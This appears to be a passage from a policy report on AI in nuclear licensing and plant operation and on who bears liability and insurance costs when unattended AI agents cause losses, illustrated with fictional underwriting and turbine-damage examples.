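The best argument for flexible staffing is that fixed requirements cost small plants far more per unit of electricity. Suppose a reactor needs four licensed operators on every shift and five crews to cover the whole week. At $200,000 each, those 20 operators cost $4 million a year. A 1,000 MW reactor that runs 95% of the time produces about 8.3 million MWh a year, so its operators cost about $0.48 per MWh. For a 5 MW reactor, the same crews would cost about $96 per MWh, which could easily exceed the price of the electricity. If a small reactor can survive any credible accident without human help, four operators per shift may add little safety for what they cost.

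A second argument is about the time and money licensing takes. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues at US national laboratories note that NuScale, a developer of small reactors, spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on one design application. They argue that Part 53 changes what the NRC reviews but not how, because the developer and the regulator still exchange documents by hand.

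One proposal would let the developer's AI agents and the regulator's agents exchange questions and answers through a shared, auditable record, while people make the final safety decisions. A review would take an estimated 15 months and cost $21–44 million, down from 42 months and $89 million. With agents but no shared record, it would take an estimated 21 months and cost $54–74 million. These figures are projections from a reconstructed baseline and a pilot, not results from a real licence review. A presidential order from May 2025 adds pressure for faster reviews by limiting those for new reactors to 18 months.

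### The case against using AI to license reactors

Guerra and Khlaaf write in their report for the AI Now Institute that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. They object to the idea that it is mainly paperwork. Engineers identify what could go wrong, compare designs and work out why the plant is safe, and the documents record that reasoning. If a language model produces the documents, a company could complete an application without doing that reasoning.

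They criticise a Microsoft proposal whose examples include asking a model to describe an image from a nuclear licence application. They argue that anyone who needs that help would not be qualified to work on a licence, and warn that even a small error in the documents could be catastrophic. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in this work.

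Their evidence on accuracy is dated. They cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and a Claude model each scored below 50% on factual questions. Developers have since released much better models, and a licensing tool would search technical documents instead of answering from memory. They also cite a medical study in which small changes in wording cut accuracy by up to 38%. That finding is more worrying, because technical documents can describe the same valve in several ways.

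Regardless of these figures, even a flawless application would not prove that the company understood its reactor. Supporters reply that experts will review every draft, but evidence on automation bias suggests that some reviewers will accept plausible errors, particularly near an 18-month deadline. An outright ban seems too broad because it could also cover a tool that only finds the right page in an old safety report. A regulator could instead question the company's engineers in person, without the tool, about why the plant is safe.

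Khlaaf also objects to using AI to run plants. She told the news site 404 Media that slides on the Department of Energy's plans included "the elimination of human intervention", which she called more ambitious and more dangerous than the uses of AI previously advertised.

British nuclear principles, which Guerra and Khlaaf cite, require a plant's owner to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of its hazards. An owner might meet that requirement without being able to explain every output of a learned controller if conventional equipment keeps the plant safe whatever the controller does. If the safety case relies on the controller, the owner must explain why the controller can be trusted in emergencies it has never encountered.

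## Who pays when an unattended agent causes a loss

The company that uses an agent usually pays first when the agent makes a mistake. Whether it gets the money back depends on its contract with the software vendor, on liability law and on its own insurance. Two fictional examples follow.

In the first, an insurer's agent misreads the turnover of 300 bakeries and binds each policy for $300 instead of $1,500. Expected claims are $900 per bakery. Suppose 100 would have paid the full price and the other 200 would have gone elsewhere. The insurer loses $1,200 of premium on each of the 100. On each of the 200, it loses the $600 by which expected claims exceed the premium. The expected loss is 100 × $1,200 + 200 × $600 = $240,000, before expenses.

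In the second case, an agent sets the steam temperature too high and damages the 100 MW steam turbine at the fictional gas plant. Repairs cost $5 million and take 60 days. If the plant normally makes $20 per MWh from the turbine, it also loses 100 × 24 × 60 × $20 = $2.88 million, for a total of $7.88 million.

| Possible payer | Underpriced policies | Damaged turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Company using the agent | Pays valid claims, and a bakery has to prove only that the policy covers its loss | Bears the repair bill and lost sales, and may owe customers who can prove it broke a supply contract |
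| Software vendor | The insurer must prove that the software fell short of the contract, and how much that cost | The owner must prove the same, and that the setpoint caused the damage |
| Model developer | Usually has no contract with the insurer, and negligence claims for purely financial loss often fail | Usually has no contract with the owner, who must prove that carelessness caused the damage |
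| Another insurance company | A reinsurer may share the claims if its contract covers these policies | The owner must prove damage of a kind that its policy covers |

The bakeries can normally keep their cheap cover unless they caused the mistake or knew about it. A company cannot easily avoid responsibility for what its software promised. For example, Air Canada was ordered to honour a discount that its chatbot invented, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter AI Central.

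Proving the cause is easier for the insurer, which can reread the 300 applications. The plant owner has to rule out a worn blade or a faulty sensor. Both may struggle to reproduce the error if the model has changed since. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, for example, allows OpenAI to update its services periodically and requires it to notify customers if an update materially reduces functionality. An update that only made the model worse at reading bakery accounts might not require notice.

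### Why software contracts leave most of the loss with the user

Anthropic's commercial terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, generally limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect damages, including lost revenue and production. If the plant owner had paid a vendor $200,000 under similar terms, it could recover at most $200,000 of its $7.88 million loss, or about 2.5%. The insurer might have trouble recovering even the capped amount, because much of its loss is premium it never collected.

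A customer may also have agreed to check the software's work. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and should not rely on factual statements without checking them independently. An insurer that lets an agent bind policies overnight has chosen not to have a person check its work, so a vendor with similar terms could blame the insurer for the loss.

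Such terms are common. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the terms of several generative AI services and found that none promised any level of quality. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that some suppliers of coding tools also require users to cover the supplier's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over its models' output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

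Vendors have a reasonable argument for these limits. A vendor with 50 customers paying $200,000 a year each has annual revenue of $10 million, and two losses like the turbine's would exceed that. Vendors also can't control what customers connect the agent to. But customers can't inspect the model or prevent a bad update, so a low limit gives the vendor less reason to prevent errors that only it can fix. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit, and courts in some countries can refuse to enforce an unreasonable one.

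### What the EU's product liability directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The recitals in the final text before signature, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extend this liability to cloud software and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

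Neither loss qualifies for compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out the insurer and the power company. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as the turbine, and purely financial loss does not create liability by itself.

If the turbine threw a blade and injured a visiting technician, though, the technician could claim from the vendor. He would have to prove that he was injured, that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If he presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court could order the vendor to disclose relevant logs. If the vendor refused, the court would presume that the software was defective unless the vendor proved otherwise. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if the technician showed that it was likely and technical complexity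 made it excessively difficult to prove.

The vendor could not use its contract with the plant owner to limit what it owed the technician. It also could not avoid liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later update under its control. A power company that developed the agent for its own use would count as the manufacturer and face the same claim. The directive does not cover nuclear accidents for which international conventions already govern liability.

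Electricity also counts as a product under the directive, so a household might claim from the power company if a surge destroyed its freezer. A claim over an outage fits the directive less well, because the company has supplied nothing that could be defective.

These rights depend on national law, and many countries are late in passing it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. The article does not count Germany as finished, although it had published its law on 27 October. That law takes effect on 9 December and lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's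 *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the government said it would meet the deadline. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, older software stays under the old rules at first, but a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. This could affect many older agents, because few go long without an update.

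The EU had also planned a law to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Companies like the two in these examples therefore still depend on contracts and national law. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

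### Which insurance policies might pay

The plant owner's best chance of recovering the loss is its property insurance, if that includes machinery breakdown. Such policies typically cover sudden damage but not gradual wear. They might pay for a turbine that failed within minutes of a bad setpoint, but not for one that ran 10 °C too hot for months because a sensor had drifted. Recovering lost income requires business interruption cover, which Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) suggests may apply to AI failures under property or cyber policies. An insurer that pays can usually pursue the software vendor in the owner's place, but it is bound by the owner's contract with the vendor, including the cap on liability.

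Cyber insurance mainly covers computer break-ins and data breaches. Some policies also cover system failures that no intruder caused, but many exclude physical damage.

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when someone else claims against the policyholder, so it would not reimburse the insurer for underpricing its own policies. If a managing general agent had used the software to underwrite on the insurer's behalf, the insurer could claim against that firm, and the firm's policy might pay.

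These policies generally require a wrongful act. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a British law firm that represents policyholders, argues that showing an agent misbehaved is unlikely to be enough. The claimant must show that the company using it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the problem. In a medical example from National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, a doctor who misses an error in an AI-written note faces an ordinary malpractice claim. But if the note triggers a prescription without anyone reading it, it is less clear that a professional made a mistake.

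An underwriting agent that binds policies unattended has the same problem, but a claimant can often find an earlier human failure, such as setting too high an authority limit or skipping tests. If nobody did anything wrong, the company may not be liable, in which case it needs no liability cover. The gap matters most when a company is liable without fault, for example because it guaranteed a result in a contract.

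The number of claims a loss counts as can matter as much as its cause. Suppose the managing general agent's policy has a $25,000 deductible for each claim, and the insurer claims $240,000 for the 300 underpriced policies. If they count as one claim, the policy pays $215,000. If each counts separately, the average loss is $800, and the policy pays nothing. Stewarts warn that there is no settled way for insurers to group thousands of actions by one agent.

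Shareholders might also sue the directors of either company for poor oversight. Directors' and officers' insurance may cover the defence costs and any settlement, but it does not pay to repair the turbine or make up the missing premiums.

### How far AI exclusions have spread

Many older policies cover AI losses because they don't mention AI, but insurers have begun to exclude these losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard American policy wording, published optional exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three of them, all for commercial general liability insurance, which covers injury to other people and damage to their property. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, a category that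 includes defamation, and the third applies to finished products and completed work.

These forms would affect an injured technician's claim more than either company's own loss. They also apply only to generative AI, which probably includes an agent built on a language model but might not include a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

Other exclusions are broader. The insurer Berkley has one for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. It could remove cover for the managing general agent's underpricing even if a person had also made a mistake.

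Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, has the best available count. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. A record shows that an insurer can use an exclusion in a state, but not how many policies contain it. AIG, for instance, asked regulators for permission to use an exclusion but said it had "no plans to implement" it, AI Central reports. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

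In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still called the rollout of these exclusions limited, and Stewarts say they are not yet common in cyber insurance. Filings have spread quickly, but nobody seems to know how many customers have lost cover. There is also no leading court decision on how to interpret the exclusions.

Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover instead. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, so a vendor's update could leave a customer uninsured. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which might rule out almost any language-model agent. An insurer may also have grounds to cancel a policy if the customer misdescribed its use of AI when applying.

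### When one fault causes many claims

Correlated errors can make one insurer's portfolio less predictable, and a shared model can do the same across many companies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from an agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the companies use one model and a single fault would hit them together, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

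According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million from one company. He was concerned that a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Plant software could cause simultaneous losses on a smaller scale. If one update damaged a turbine at each of 50 plants, and each loss matched the example, the total would be $394 million.

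Companies give the same model different instructions, tools and limits, so one fault is unlikely to harm all of them equally. Still, an insurer can't estimate how much its customers' losses would overlap unless it knows which models they use. If its own underwriting agent used the faulty model, the insurer could also misprice policies while receiving claims from the model's other users.

### Will insurers regulate agents?

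PYMNTS suggests that insurers could become AI's "unlikely private regulators" by making cover depend on approval thresholds, monitoring and audit trails. AI Central argues that insurers could act faster than governments. One precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, which insured and inspected boilers in the nineteenth century. Another is cyber insurance, where many insurers now expect customers to use multi-factor login.

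Insurers' early responses to AI have been modest. They have added questions about AI to application forms, and some dedicated policies restrict which model a customer can use. Lockton, a broker, warns that autonomous transactions could change how insurers underwrite and price risks (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Lockton earns money by arranging insurance, and its prediction is not evidence that insurers have already changed agents' limits.

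An insurer that excludes AI also gives up its influence, because a customer with no cover to lose has no reason to follow the insurer's conditions. Competition also weakens strict conditions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers may charge for the risk instead. Insurers can't yet tell which controls deserve a discount, because they have so few past losses to study.

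Insurance may encourage companies to use more agents. In a simulation from *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), the availability of cover made it easier for industries that were more sensitive to risk to adopt AI. The vendor with the lowest average error also had a relatively high risk of extreme losses, so an insurer that rewarded average accuracy could favour the wrong product. These results come from a model of the economy, not observations of real insurers, but the mechanism is plausible.

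Cost will probably determine which controls insurers can demand. At $60 a review, having an underwriter approve 10,000 decisions costs $600,000. A 20% discount on a $200,000 liability premium saves only $40,000, so a company would not pay for the reviews to get the discount, though it might if the insurer refused cover without them. Logs and a nightly cap on new policies cost far less, and logs also help an insurer investigate a claim, so insurers are more likely to require these two controls than human approval of every action.

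Liability insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that never becomes a claim. They may not care if an agent wrongly refuses to cover a bakery that never complains. Since an insurer can't normally insure itself against underpricing, pressure on its underwriting agent would have to come mainly from reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators.
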